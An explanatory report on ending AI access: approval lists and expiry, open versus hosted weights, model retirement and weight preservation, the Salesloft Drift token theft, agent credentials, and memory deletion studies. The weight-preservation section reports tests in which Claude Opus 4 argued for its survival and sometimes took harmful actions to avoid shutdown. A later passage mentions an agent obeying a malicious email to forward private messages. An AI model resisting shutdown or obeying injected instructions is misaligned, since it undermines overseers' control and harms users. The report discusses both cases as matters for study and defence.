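Mythos 5 partially returned under a system of approved users. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that organisations on the approved list no longer needed a licence, but that Lutnick's letter reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to reconsider the licence requirements if circumstances changed. As Axios describes it, the letter let the government revoke approvals but set no expiry date for them.

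Revocation depends on someone noticing that an organisation should no longer have access. A new owner might buy the organisation, for example, or the team that needed the model might disband. If approvals expired, the organisation would lose access unless it showed again that it qualified.

Suppose a developer approves 200 organisations, about as many as had access to Mythos through Glasswing in early June, and each approval lasts a year. If an organisation stops qualifying at a random point in the year and nobody notices, it keeps access for another six months on average and twelve at most. With three-month approvals, those figures fall to six weeks and three months, but the developer has to do 800 reviews a year instead of 200, and each one has to be thorough enough to detect the change. A developer would presumably want short approvals for a model like Mythos 5 and longer ones for less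 dangerous models, and would still need to revoke access in urgent cases.

### If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on June 9, everyone who downloaded them before the order would still have the model. The order could have ended only Anthropic's own service, and anyone running the weights themselves could have left out the new classifier. Bengio and colleagues call open-weight releases irreversible for this reason.

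US export rules may not apply to such a model either. Harvard Law Review notes that they exempt software that is already widely available. inno3, a French consultancy, argues that open models are in principle entirely outside these rules, which makes open release a way for developers to protect themselves from sudden shutdowns.

A developer can publish the weights of a model it has been hosting, but it can't make the model private again afterward. This is a good reason to test a model more thoroughly before an open release than before a hosted one. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that released weights "cannot be withdrawn" and are very hard to monitor. He opposed a ban on open-weight models but proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also mentioned modular training, the approach behind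 GRAM, as a possible way to make open releases safer.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that tests before an open release include retraining the model to cause harm, since attackers can do the same. It also calls for tools that trace harmful models after release, because prevention may fail. Tracing might help the police find someone who misuses a model, but it would not remove the other copies.

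### The case for access that nobody can withdraw

Supporters of open weights see it as an advantage that developers can't recall them. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices, retires the model or receives a government order. Anastasia Stasenko, who founded the open-model company Pleias, argues in *The Commons we have not (yet) created* that the Fable suspension exposed a weakness Europe already had, because its companies had built applications on models that someone else could switch off.

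Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August, makes a similar argument for American customers. Open weights let an organisation keep control of its data, adapt a model to its needs and avoid depending on one supplier. If the country relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they think wide access makes AI safer because more people can find flaws and build defences.

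Amodei agrees that open weights improve competition and give customers more control, but doubts that they generally help defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and the signatories include chip makers and cloud companies that earn money when customers run models themselves.

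Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, adds that restricting access may move the risk elsewhere. People who lose a supervised service may turn to unapproved tools, foreign suppliers or smuggled chips, and use them unmonitored. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 percent said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools. The survey shows that workers get around workplace rules, but it is weaker evidence about attackers who have lost a particular model, because the most dangerous abilities may have no equally good substitute.

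Gomes also shows why open weights don't guarantee access. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of these offer the graphics chips that large models need. A country without such chips can download the largest open model but may have to run a much smaller one. A foreign government could also restrict sales of new chips, though the machines a hospital already owns would keep running.

Being unable to recall a model does the public little harm if the model has no dangerous abilities, and Amodei himself calls such models a public good. The disagreement is mainly about models that are close to being able to help someone do serious harm. Publishing one of these by mistake can't be undone, but if it is withheld unnecessarily, people are left dependent on a service that can disappear overnight.

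### Retirement dates

Most models become unavailable through planned retirement. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the stages. An active model is fully supported. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic has set a retirement date and recommended a replacement. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. For example, on November 23, 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would be retired 60 days later, on January 22, 2027. Opus 3 got 189 days' notice, from June 30, 2025 to January 5, 2026.

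The dates Anthropic gives for active models are the earliest at which it might retire them, unlike the expiry date on a key or licence, which is the latest time at which someone can use a model. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had a retirement date of "not sooner than October 15, 2026" and was still active at the end of November. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the Claude models they operate, so a model Anthropic has retired from its own service may still be running on theirs.

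Anthropic retires models mainly to save money and computing capacity. It says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number it serves. Saving money and capacity doesn't require ending all use of an old model, and Anthropic made an exception for Opus 3. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the retired model through the Claude website, and others can request access through the API. Anthropic has not promised to do this for later models.

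### Keeping the weights

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. Deleting the weights would make it impossible to bring a model back. Researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones, and some users prefer a particular model even when its replacement is more capable.

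Anthropic's safety reason for keeping the weights comes from tests of how models respond to being replaced. In fictional scenarios, testers told Claude Opus 4 that the company would take it offline and replace it with another model. It argued for its survival, especially when the replacement would not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but sometimes took harmful actions to avoid the shutdown when the scenario offered no other options. Keeping the weights makes retirement less final, and Anthropic hopes this will give models less reason to resist. The announcement reports no test of whether a model behaves better after learning that its weights will be kept. Anthropic also trains models to respond better to the prospect of retirement, which addresses the behaviour more directly.

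The most speculative reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic is unsure whether they do, but it interviews each model before retiring it and records any preferences. It acknowledges that the interview setting can bias the answers. Opus 3 asked for somewhere to publish its reflections, and the company gave it a newsletter. Storing the weights is cheap compared with running the model, and it at least leaves time to find out whether models have morally relevant interests.

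However, preserved weights can still be stolen. If a thief had copied Opus 3's weights in December 2025, retiring the model the next month would not have affected the stolen copy, and a second thief could still have taken the weights Anthropic kept. The same was true of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 during the June suspension, when Anthropic stopped answering requests but still had the weights.

Retirement could reduce the risk of future theft if the developer moved the weights from many working servers to a few encrypted copies offline, with the key split between several people. This doesn't work for a model like Opus 3 that still has users. Deleting every copy would prevent future theft, but it would also end the research and any chance of restoring the model.

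The danger of a stolen model depends on what it can do. A stolen copy of Opus 3, which dates from March 2024, would give an attacker little that newer public models don't offer. Mythos 5 is much more capable, and the same promise of preservation covers it. Its hacking skills should become less useful as defenders fix the flaws it can find, but knowledge of how to make a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades. A developer that promises to preserve such a model therefore has to protect it for as long as that knowledge remains dangerous.

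### Scientific papers about retired models

Retiring a model makes research that used it harder to check. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for the names of language models that researchers had used. They counted 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models in 5,242 papers. For 3,715 of these mentions, or 41.6 percent, the model had a retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. For 256, the developer had already retired the model when the paper came out.

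Peer review and publication can take up much of the time a model is available. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that mention it appeared after its retirement. A doctor who reads one of them can't run the same model on new patients' records to see whether the result holds.

Wolfrath and colleagues did not try to repeat the experiments, so the 41.6 percent figure shows only how many results may become impossible to reproduce. It probably overstates the loss in some cases, because the study counts Opus 3 as retired even though researchers can still ask Anthropic for access. It may understate the problem in others, because a company can change a hosted model without changing its name, and an experiment may then give different results in May than it did in March.

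Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models for research that must remain reproducible over a long period, and archiving the weights with the paper. This suits models that are safe to release publicly. For a restricted model such as Mythos 5, a developer could instead let approved researchers run the preserved weights on its own servers, as Anthropic does on request for Opus 3. Reproducing the research would then depend on the developer staying in business and continuing to grant access.

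## Expiring credentials for AI agents: the Salesloft Drift theft

Suspending a model stops every agent that runs on it. A company often needs something narrower, such as ending one agent's access to its customer records while other agents keep working. It can do this by cancelling that agent's credentials (its passwords, keys and tokens) or letting them expire. In August 2025 someone used credentials belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent, to copy records from many companies. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

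### Access tokens and refresh tokens

An agent that reads mail or edits customer records has to show the mail server or database that someone with the right to grant access has done so. The crudest way is to give the agent a person's password. According to IDPro, an association of identity specialists, website operators once asked people for their passwords for other services, stored them, and logged in to collect whatever data they thought necessary.

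OAuth is the standard that largely replaced this practice. The user logs in to the service and grants a permission, such as reading customer records. The service then issues an access token, a string of characters that the agent sends with each request. The token covers only what the user approved and typically expires after about an hour. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them.

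An agent that works overnight can't ask its user to log in every hour, so the service usually also issues a refresh token, which may last for months. The agent sends the refresh token only to the server that issues tokens, which returns a new access token.

Access tokens are short-lived partly because they can be hard to cancel. Many services check that the issuer signed the token but not whether the issuer has since revoked it, so a revoked token can keep working until it expires. Some services instead give the agent an API key, a fixed secret that usually works until someone replaces it.

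### How the thieves used Drift's tokens

Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors, and many connected it to Salesforce, a service that stores customer records. Salesloft, which sells Drift, therefore held tokens for hundreds of its customers' Salesforce accounts.

According to notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the break-in began with the company's GitHub account, which the intruder used between March and June 2025. The intruder later took the tokens from Drift's cloud servers, so they didn't need to trick the chatbot.

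According to Google's report on the case, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the thefts from Salesforce lasted from August 8 to at least August 18. The intruder exported large amounts of data and then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on August 20. The intruder had also used Drift tokens on August 9 to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on August 28 and revoked those tokens too.

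The stolen records were mostly business contact details and the text of customer-support cases. The security company Zscaler lost names, phone numbers, licensing details and some support text, according to CyberScoop. The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce data was safe but that the theft had exposed one email account.

The internet security company Cloudflare (2025) published the most detailed timeline. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account at 22:14 on August 12 and spent the next few days studying how the account was organised. On August 17, the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases between 11:11:56 and 11:15:18. Salesloft revoked the tokens on August 20, and Cloudflare learned of the theft on August 23.

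### The exposure window in numbers

Suppose a credential lasts for a time L, a thief copies it at a random moment in that period, and the thief needs a time c to finish the job. If nobody notices and the thief can't renew the credential,

chance that the thief finishes = (L − c) / L when c is less than L, and 0 otherwise.

At Cloudflare, c, the time from the first login to the end of the copying, was about 109 hours. A thief with only a one-hour access token would have lost access by 23:14 on August 12, after seeing little more than a list of the types of records in the account. Expiry alone would therefore have stopped the theft at the pace the thief worked.

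But the copying took only 202 seconds. A thief who had already learned the layout of Salesforce accounts at other companies could have started copying at once. With c at 202 seconds, the chance of finishing before the token expires is 94 percent for a one-hour token, 78 percent for a fifteen-minute token and 33 percent for a five-minute token. Only a token that lasted less than 202 seconds would have been certain to expire before the copying finished.

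A thief who steals a refresh token can keep getting new access tokens, so it doesn't matter that each access token expires quickly. A new 90-day refresh token stolen on August 8 would work until November 6 unless revoked. In the Drift case, revocation ended the thief's access after 12 days, but the thief had already copied Cloudflare's records.

Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for services connected to its Salesforce account every week. With L at 168 hours and c at 109, the thief's chance of finishing would have been about 35 percent. This assumes the thief couldn't get the replacement, but an intruder still inside Drift's servers might have copied it.

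A scheme called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) binds a token to one machine. The agent's machine creates a private key and signs each request with it. The service rejects the token if the signature is missing or wrong, so a copy of the token is useless on another machine.

| What the thief copies | Longest use if nobody notices | Would expiry alone have protected Cloudflare's cases? |
|---|---|---|
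| One-hour access token | One hour | Yes at the thief's actual speed, but probably not against a faster thief |
| 90-day refresh token | 90 days | No |
| One-hour token bound to Drift's machine | None on another machine, if the private key stays secret | Expiry would not matter, because the copied token would never have worked |

Binding would have failed if Drift had kept the private keys beside the tokens and the intruder had taken both. A security chip that signs requests without releasing its key would have prevented the theft of the keys. The intruder could then have sent requests only through Drift's machines, and only while they still had access to them.

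A simpler measure might also have worked: setting customers' Salesforce accounts to accept Drift's tokens only from known internet addresses. Salesloft says that genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of addresses, and the intruder used others, so accounts with this restriction would have rejected the logins. Cloudflare recommends such restrictions.

### What remains after revocation

Expiring or revoking a credential blocks further requests but can't retrieve data the thief already has, as API Evangelist (2026), a site about software interfaces, points out.

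Stolen data can also contain other credentials, each with its own exposure window. Cloudflare's customers had sometimes pasted secrets into support messages, and the company found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all in late August, more than a week after the theft, and saw no sign of misuse.

The intruder had tried another Cloudflare customer's token on August 9, three days before first entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account. The attempt failed because the token, whose origin is unclear, was no longer valid. A company can make a stolen credential useless by cancelling it, but it has no such remedy when someone copies its customers' names, phone numbers or private messages.

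### How many credentials never expire

Available measurements suggest that many AI agents use credentials that never expire. *The State of Developer Risk 2026*, by the security company BlueFlag, found that 99 percent of the code repository access tokens it measured had no expiry date. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *99% of repository access tokens never expire*, 84 percent also allowed changes to the code, and 47 percent had gone unused for more than 90 days without anyone revoking them. In six in ten organisations with AI activity, agents used tokens that could copy every repository. BlueFlag sells products for this problem. Its 99 percent figure covers tokens for all kinds of automated tools, so the share for agents alone may differ.

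Many agents reach outside services through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88 percent needed credentials. About 53 percent relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5 percent used OAuth. The paper also cites a search of public GitHub pages that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 (about 9 percent) still worked.

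Companies rarely replace these secrets on schedule. SC Media's *Survey* reports that 92 percent of firms surveyed by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, did not replace machine credentials every 90 days. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found that working credentials exposed on websites stayed public for 12 months on average. Expiry would matter most in such cases, because nobody seems to be monitoring the credentials.

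Even companies that monitor their AI agents are slow to detect a compromise. Organisations surveyed for the Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* estimated that they take 14 hours on average to detect a compromised agent and nearly a week more to contain it. If these estimates are roughly right, a one-hour token usually expires long before anyone knows to revoke it.

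### Guidance for shorter and narrower permissions

In May 2026, six cyber-security agencies from five countries issued joint guidance, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre published as *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It warns that attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations leave the keys unchanged, share them among agents or protect them badly. It also warns against checking an agent's permissions only when the agent starts. In one fictional scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts and never reviews the decision. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent made the requests.

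*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, sets baseline lifetimes for tokens used by federal agencies and their cloud providers. It allows some flexibility for services that can revoke tokens and detect theft. This makes sense because a long-lived token is less dangerous if someone can cancel it quickly.

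NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, argues that developers already have most of what they need. Existing standards let them issue short-lived tokens that work with one service and permit only certain actions, and DPoP can protect against many token thefts. The post recommends giving each agent its own identity rather than a person's login, so that a company can tell from its logs who did what and can cut off the agent without locking out the person.

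Standards specific to agents are less advanced. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing standards apply to agents. The proposal drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

Another approach is to keep credentials away from the agent. *AI Identity* (2026) describes vaults that store the real secret and give the agent only a reference to it, called a handle. When the agent needs to update a record, it presents the handle, and the vault either makes the request itself or returns a token for that one action. Cancelling the handle revokes the agent's access. The vault also keeps long-lived secrets out of the agent's stored memory.

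A vault protects against a compromised agent but creates a valuable target for attackers. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) notes that hosted agent platforms concentrate credentials, and cites a 2024 case of unauthorised access to secrets stored by the AI platform Hugging Face. Drift had the same weakness, since one break-in exposed tokens for hundreds of companies.

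An agent can still misuse a short-lived, bound token. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that proving possession of a key doesn't prove that the model chose an authorised action. If an agent follows instructions in a malicious email to forward private messages, its request still comes from the right machine with a valid token. Limiting the token to reading mail would block the forwarding, but expiry would not.

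### Revoking a chain of agents

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents. An assistant asked to arrange a conference might hand the travel arrangements to a second agent, which hands the payments to a third. If the user then revokes the assistant's access, the payment agent may still hold a working token.

API Evangelist asks what "revoke this agent" should cover: one token, all the tokens obtained through the same refresh token, every agent the first one started, or jobs already running. A company has to decide this beforehand and keep a record of which permission came from which. Otherwise, payments that an assistant started may continue after the company revokes the assistant's access.

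OAuth doesn't fully solve this because, according to *AI Identity*, it assumes that a person is present to consent and that one application deals directly with one service. Developers who extend it to agents often let the agents reuse the person's own token or give them broad, fixed keys. The lack of a standard format for recording a chain of delegation also holds back adoption by companies. Transaction Tokens, an emerging specification that NIST mentions, would carry the permission along the chain and help ensure that it narrows at each step.

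Revoking everything further down the chain can also remove permissions that are still valid. Suppose a sales agent and an accounts agent share a bookkeeping agent. If the company revokes the sales agent, the bookkeeping agent should lose the permissions it got from sales but keep those it got from accounts. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a proposed system that does this by treating each delegation as a separate link. A shared agent stays available as long as at least one independent chain of valid links leads to it.

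These systems depend on accurate records. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a formal result that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification of every agent after it.

### What expiry costs

A token that expires in the middle of a long task can leave the work half done. An agent paying 200 invoices might lose access after 120, or lose its connection before it learns whether payment 120 went through. The agent can save its progress and attach a unique number, called an idempotency key, to each payment. If it sends payment 120 again after getting a new token, the bank recognises the number and doesn't pay twice. Renewing the token early also helps. Progress' software documentation, *Token renewal and revocation*, suggests renewing a service account's token at, for example, 80 percent of its lifetime.

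Renewal also makes the agent depend on the service that issues tokens, which creates the same trade-off between outages and misuse as with keys that decrypt weights. An agent that renews a one-hour token at 80 percent of its lifetime can keep working through an outage of only 12 minutes, so a company might use the shortest lifetimes only for agents that can move money or read sensitive data.

Revocation can interrupt more than the compromised agent. As a precaution, Salesforce also cut its connections to Salesloft's main product, where investigators had found no malicious activity. Customers could still make calls and book meetings, but their activity didn't reach Salesforce and some sales forecasts became unavailable. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and brought it back on September 16. Separate tokens for each product and customer make it easier to cut off only those affected,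 if investigators can identify them.

Salesloft could cancel the affected OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other applications with their own API keys had to revoke those keys one by one. A customer who missed the notice could have left a stolen key working.

Automatic renewal can defeat the purpose of expiry. If an agent can renew its access indefinitely without anyone checking whether the access is still needed, a one-hour token becomes permanent in practice, for a thief as well as for the agent. One remedy is to replace the refresh token each time it is used. Suppose a thief copies a refresh token at 9:30 and the agent renews at 10:00. The server gives the agent a new refresh token and cancels the old one. If the thief tries the old one at 10:15, the server detects the reuse and revokes every token descended from it, because two parties have evidently held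 it. If the thief renews first, the agent's attempt at 10:00 triggers the same revocation.

This fails when an agent is no longer running, because it will never present the duplicate token. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that dormant agents often keep their credentials. These credentials need an end date that renewal can't extend, such as the end of the project. A person would then have to approve any further access. NIST warns that people who get too many approval requests start to click "allow" without reading them, so a company should probably ask at the end of a project rather than every hour.

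## Deleting what an agent has stored in memory

Ending a dormant agent's credentials stops it from collecting anything new but doesn't delete what it has already stored. The Drift thieves searched old support messages for passwords and keys, and an agent's memory can hold the same kinds of secrets.

An agent's memory is text, or data computed from text, that the system keeps outside the model. When a user asks something, a program searches the store, picks a few passages that look relevant and adds them to the prompt. After the exchange, it may write something new to the store. The model's weights don't change. A model that never learned a fact in training can't repeat it unless the program puts it in the prompt. Deleting a memory should therefore be much easier than removing a fact learned in training, although in practice a fact usually ends up in more than one place.

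### One door code and its copies

Suppose a user tells a household assistant on Monday that the front door code is 4417 and that a plumber will need it. The system saves the conversation as a raw record. Overnight, a model condenses the day's conversations into short notes, and one of them contains the code. For each conversation and note, the system also computes an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and adds it to a search index. On Tuesday the user asks for the code, and the system caches its answer to reply faster next time. A backup program copies everything at midnight.

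On Wednesday the user deletes Monday's conversation. The assistant can still find the code in the note, and in the cache until that entry expires. The index may still hold the conversation's embedding. If the server fails on Thursday and the operator restores Tuesday's backup, the conversation itself comes back.

### Planted secrets and the Forgetting Residue Score

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information survives this kind of deletion. The researchers added one sentence to each of 50 chat histories from LongMemEval, a test of long-term memory. In that sentence, the user mentions a private session token such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829. There are about 5.6 billion possible tokens of this form, so a model that repeats the right one must have got it from memory. The researchers then tried to extract the token by asking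 for it directly, by asking what the agent remembered about the user, and by posing as developers who needed a data dump.

The researchers first compared ways of storing the conversations. When the system kept the raw text, testers extracted 83 percent of the tokens from an agent running Gemma 3 12B and 72 percent from one running GPT-4o-mini. When it kept only a summary of key personal facts, these figures fell to 20 and 26 percent. The agents remained almost as good at answering questions that required remembering the user, with Gemma's score falling from 59 to 56 percent.

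The benefit was somewhat smaller in larger tests. With 500 histories and three passages retrieved per question, the extraction rate for Gemma fell from 83 to 30 percent. The benefit also depends on the type of secret. Summaries tend to drop random strings and keep facts that a model can paraphrase, which is why the agents stayed useful. A summary that omits a session token may well keep a medical diagnosis, so these figures probably overstate the protection for ordinary personal information.

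Summarizing also creates a second copy to delete. To measure what remains after deletion, Chen and colleagues defined a Forgetting Residue Score for each tier of memory (here, the raw records and the summaries):

residue in a tier = share of planted secrets that testers can still extract from that tier after deletion,

worst-tier residue = the highest of these shares.

If testers recover nothing from the raw records of 50 users but find ten tokens in the summaries, the residues are 0 and 0.20, so the worst-tier residue is 0.20. Averaging the two residues to 0.10 would understate the danger, because an attacker needs only one copy.

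The table gives the worst-tier residue, in percent, for systems that store both raw text and key-fact summaries.

| How the system deletes the secret | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Removes it from the raw text only | 20 | 22 |
| Also writes new summaries from the cleaned text | 11 | 10 |
| Full purge: removes it from every tier and recomputes the embeddings | 0 | 0 |
| Tombstone: replaces it with a "redacted" marker in every tier and recomputes the embeddings | 0 | 0 |

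Deleting only the raw text was no better than deleting nothing, because the secret could still be found in the summaries. Chen and colleagues explain that writing new summaries helped less than one would expect because the system had not fully removed the old ones first. A more careful version of this method might work as well as a purge.

A tombstone replaces only the deleted value and keeps the rest of the sentence, so anyone reading the memory can see that the user once had a session token and that someone removed it. The researchers included this method partly to test whether a model would guess the missing value from the surrounding words, and none did. This is unsurprising for a random token, but a model might more easily guess the drug in "I take [redacted] for my diabetes".

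The experiment found no leaks in 50 histories, but the true leak rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. Deletion was also easier than it usually is, because the program had the exact string to search for and only two tiers to clean, with no caches or backups.

### Asking an agent to forget

Users generally ask an agent to forget something in ordinary language, and the system has to work out which records they mean. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 long artificial conversations containing 135 requests to forget something. Some requests concerned a single fact, and others a whole subject, such as everything medical, or a whole period. Each conversation had a second version without the requests. A system got credit for forgetting a fact only if it remembered the fact in that version, so a system that had never stored the fact couldn't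 pass.

The researchers tested six memory systems with up to three language models each. The best combination fully satisfied two of the 135 requests, and most combinations satisfied none. The standard was strict, because a system had to stop giving the fact when asked directly, withstand five kinds of manipulated question, still answer questions about unrelated facts, and be able to learn a new fact of the same type. But the systems also did badly on the easiest part, handling only between 7 and 41 percent of the deleted or replaced facts correctly when asked directly.

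Most of the failures happen because the request never leads to a deletion. The simplest system stores "please forget my address" as another message, alongside the one containing the address. SimpleMem condenses each stretch of conversation into notes and never edits them, so a later request has no effect on them. Mem0 can update its records, but with GPT-5.6-Luna it remembered 90 percent of the facts in the twin conversations and correctly forgot or replaced only 8.5 percent.

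LangMem does delete records, but with GPT-5.6-Luna it also removed facts nobody had mentioned, including a user's street address, and correctly answered only 20 percent of the questions about unrelated facts. Over-deletion probably explains only part of that low score, because LangMem had also failed to store about half of the target facts. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it kept 74 percent of unrelated facts and did better overall than any other memory system. A developer who changes the underlying model should therefore test deletion again.

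Replacing a fact worked better than deleting one. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 62 percent of the time. But the old value usually stayed in the store, and manipulated questions often revealed it. A user who corrects an old address may get the right answer from then on even though the old address is still stored.

Xie and colleagues tested only conversational memory, using synthetic conversations. Agents that use tools can also leave the same facts in logs and outside services, so real systems may do worse at deleting them.

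### Thirteen configurations and 385 cases

Yang (2026), in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, looked more closely at why designs fail by comparing thirteen configurations of memory systems on 385 short cases. In each case, the tester stores some facts, tells the system to replace or delete one of them, and then runs a search. The system passes if the top ten results include everything that should remain and nothing that should be gone. A program checks the results for exact strings, so no language model has to judge them.

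The configurations differ mainly in whether and when they use a language model. Some systems use none and match records by keywords or embedding similarity. Others use one to label and link facts when storing them. Yang also added a model that runs only when someone requests a change, and it decides which records the request covers. The table shows the percentage of cases that two of the systems, Lethe and Mem0, passed with and without a model.

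| Kind of case | Lethe, keywords | Mem0, similarity | Mem0, model at storage | Lethe, model at deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same identifier, typed differently | 5 | 47 | 100 | 92 |
| Same name in another script | 0 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| Two identifiers that begin alike | 82 | 31 | 0 | 79 |
| Fact replaced by a later, dated one | 100 | 100 | 8 | 100 |
| One of two facts in a sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 78 |
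| All 385 cases | 63 | 68 | 44 | 92 |

Keyword matching fails when the request and the record spell a name differently. If a customer asks a company to delete everything about "Alexei" and the record has the name in Cyrillic, the system finds nothing to delete. Similarity matching catches more of these variants but also matches alice@x with alice.smith@x, which may belong to different customers. A model that processes facts as they are stored identifies two spellings as the same person, but in Mem0 it tends to link the old and new facts and keep both. Yang ran Mem0 with a different model from the one its instructions were written for, which may have lowered Mem0's score.

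At the time of deletion, a model can read the request and the candidate records together. This took 2.3 seconds per case, compared with 74 milliseconds without the model, and cost about $0.17 for the whole test. Ordinary searches don't call the model, so they are no slower.

Some systems failed for other reasons. MemPalace, which is designed to keep everything word for word, has no way to delete anything and passed no cases. Graphiti and HippoRAG, two systems that turn text into a graph of linked facts, passed fewer than one in ten of the cases they could attempt. Graphiti's score is hard to interpret because it rewrites facts in its own words and the test checks for the original wording.

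Lethe is Yang's own system, but the benefit doesn't depend on it, since adding the same kind of model to LangGraph, a competitor's store, raised LangGraph's score to 93 percent. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the added model raised scores by 28 to 30 points on the main test but by 12 to 18 on 77 cases that four outsiders wrote. No system passed much more than half of those cases.

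The test also checks only what a search returns. Many systems can either purge a record or "release" it, which only removes it from search results. A system that hides a record but keeps it on disk can still pass. This may be enough protection against someone who can only talk to the agent, but a thief who copies the disk still gets the record.

### Pruning bad experience

Developers also delete memories to make agents more reliable. Many agents save each task along with what they did, and later retrieve similar tasks as examples. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output too, which they call experience-following.

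Reusing stored work helps an agent when that work was good. When it was bad, the agent repeats the mistake and may save the result as another bad example to follow. In the 2025 version of the study, an agent that answered questions about hospital records started with 100 correct examples. It was right 16.9 percent of the time when it saved nothing new, 13.0 percent when it saved every task, and 38.9 percent when it saved only the tasks it had got right. Saving only those tasks also left it with less than half as many records as saving every task.

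The researchers then tested two rules for deleting records:

- Delete a record if the agent has retrieved it no more than α times in the latest period.
- Delete a record if the agent has retrieved it more than n times and the average score of the resulting tasks is at most β.

Suppose n is 5 and β is 0.5. If the agent has used a record as an example for six tasks and got only one of them right, the record's average score is 0.17, which is below β, so it is deleted. A record used only twice is kept however badly those tasks went, because two results are too few to judge by.

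The first rule only counts retrievals, but the second rule and the decision to save a task both depend on judging how well the task went. That judgement can come from a reliable check (the experiments used the known correct answers) or from a language model's rating. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the number of records left at the end in brackets. The network agent identifies types of attack from internet traffic.

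| Deletion rule | Hospital records, reliable check | Network attacks, reliable check | Network attacks, model's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 (1,012) | 63.3 (860) | 60.7 (1,083) |
| Rarely used records | 39.0 (302) | 61.8 (148) | 59.6 (163) |
| Records with poor results | 42.7 (784) | 67.7 (755) | 53.1 (1,115) |
| Both | 42.9 (248) | 63.5 (82) | 53.8 (160) |

Deleting rarely used records made the memory much smaller and hardly changed accuracy. Deleting records with poor results improved accuracy when a reliable check identified them. When a language model judged the results instead, accuracy fell by almost eight points because the model sometimes discarded good examples. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, and a current model would probably judge better, but an agent doing work that is hard to check would still sometimes discard good examples.

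The second rule removed some records that looked like good matches for new tasks but gave the agent little help. A developer who reviews each record only when the agent saves it would miss these. Xiong and colleagues suggest using the results of later tasks to label the quality of stored records, which requires no separate labeling work.

Other recent systems prune as part of a larger design, which makes it harder to tell how much the pruning contributes. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2026) describes a memory that adds tested lessons and removes outdated ones. An 8-billion-weight model with this memory outperformed a 14-billion-weight model without any. Jiang (2026), in *Memory as a Controlled Process*, reports that learned memory management raised task success by up to 15.2 points over several simpler methods and used 5 to 20 percent fewer tokens.

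### Scoring by age, use and relevance

When a memory has a fixed size, the system has to choose what to discard. Fofadiya and Tiwari (2026), in *Novel Memory Forgetting Techniques for Autonomous AI Agents*, give each record a score,

score = α × recency + β × frequency of use + γ × similarity to the current question,

where α, β and γ are weights that the developer chooses. The system then keeps the set of records with the highest total score that fits within the limit.

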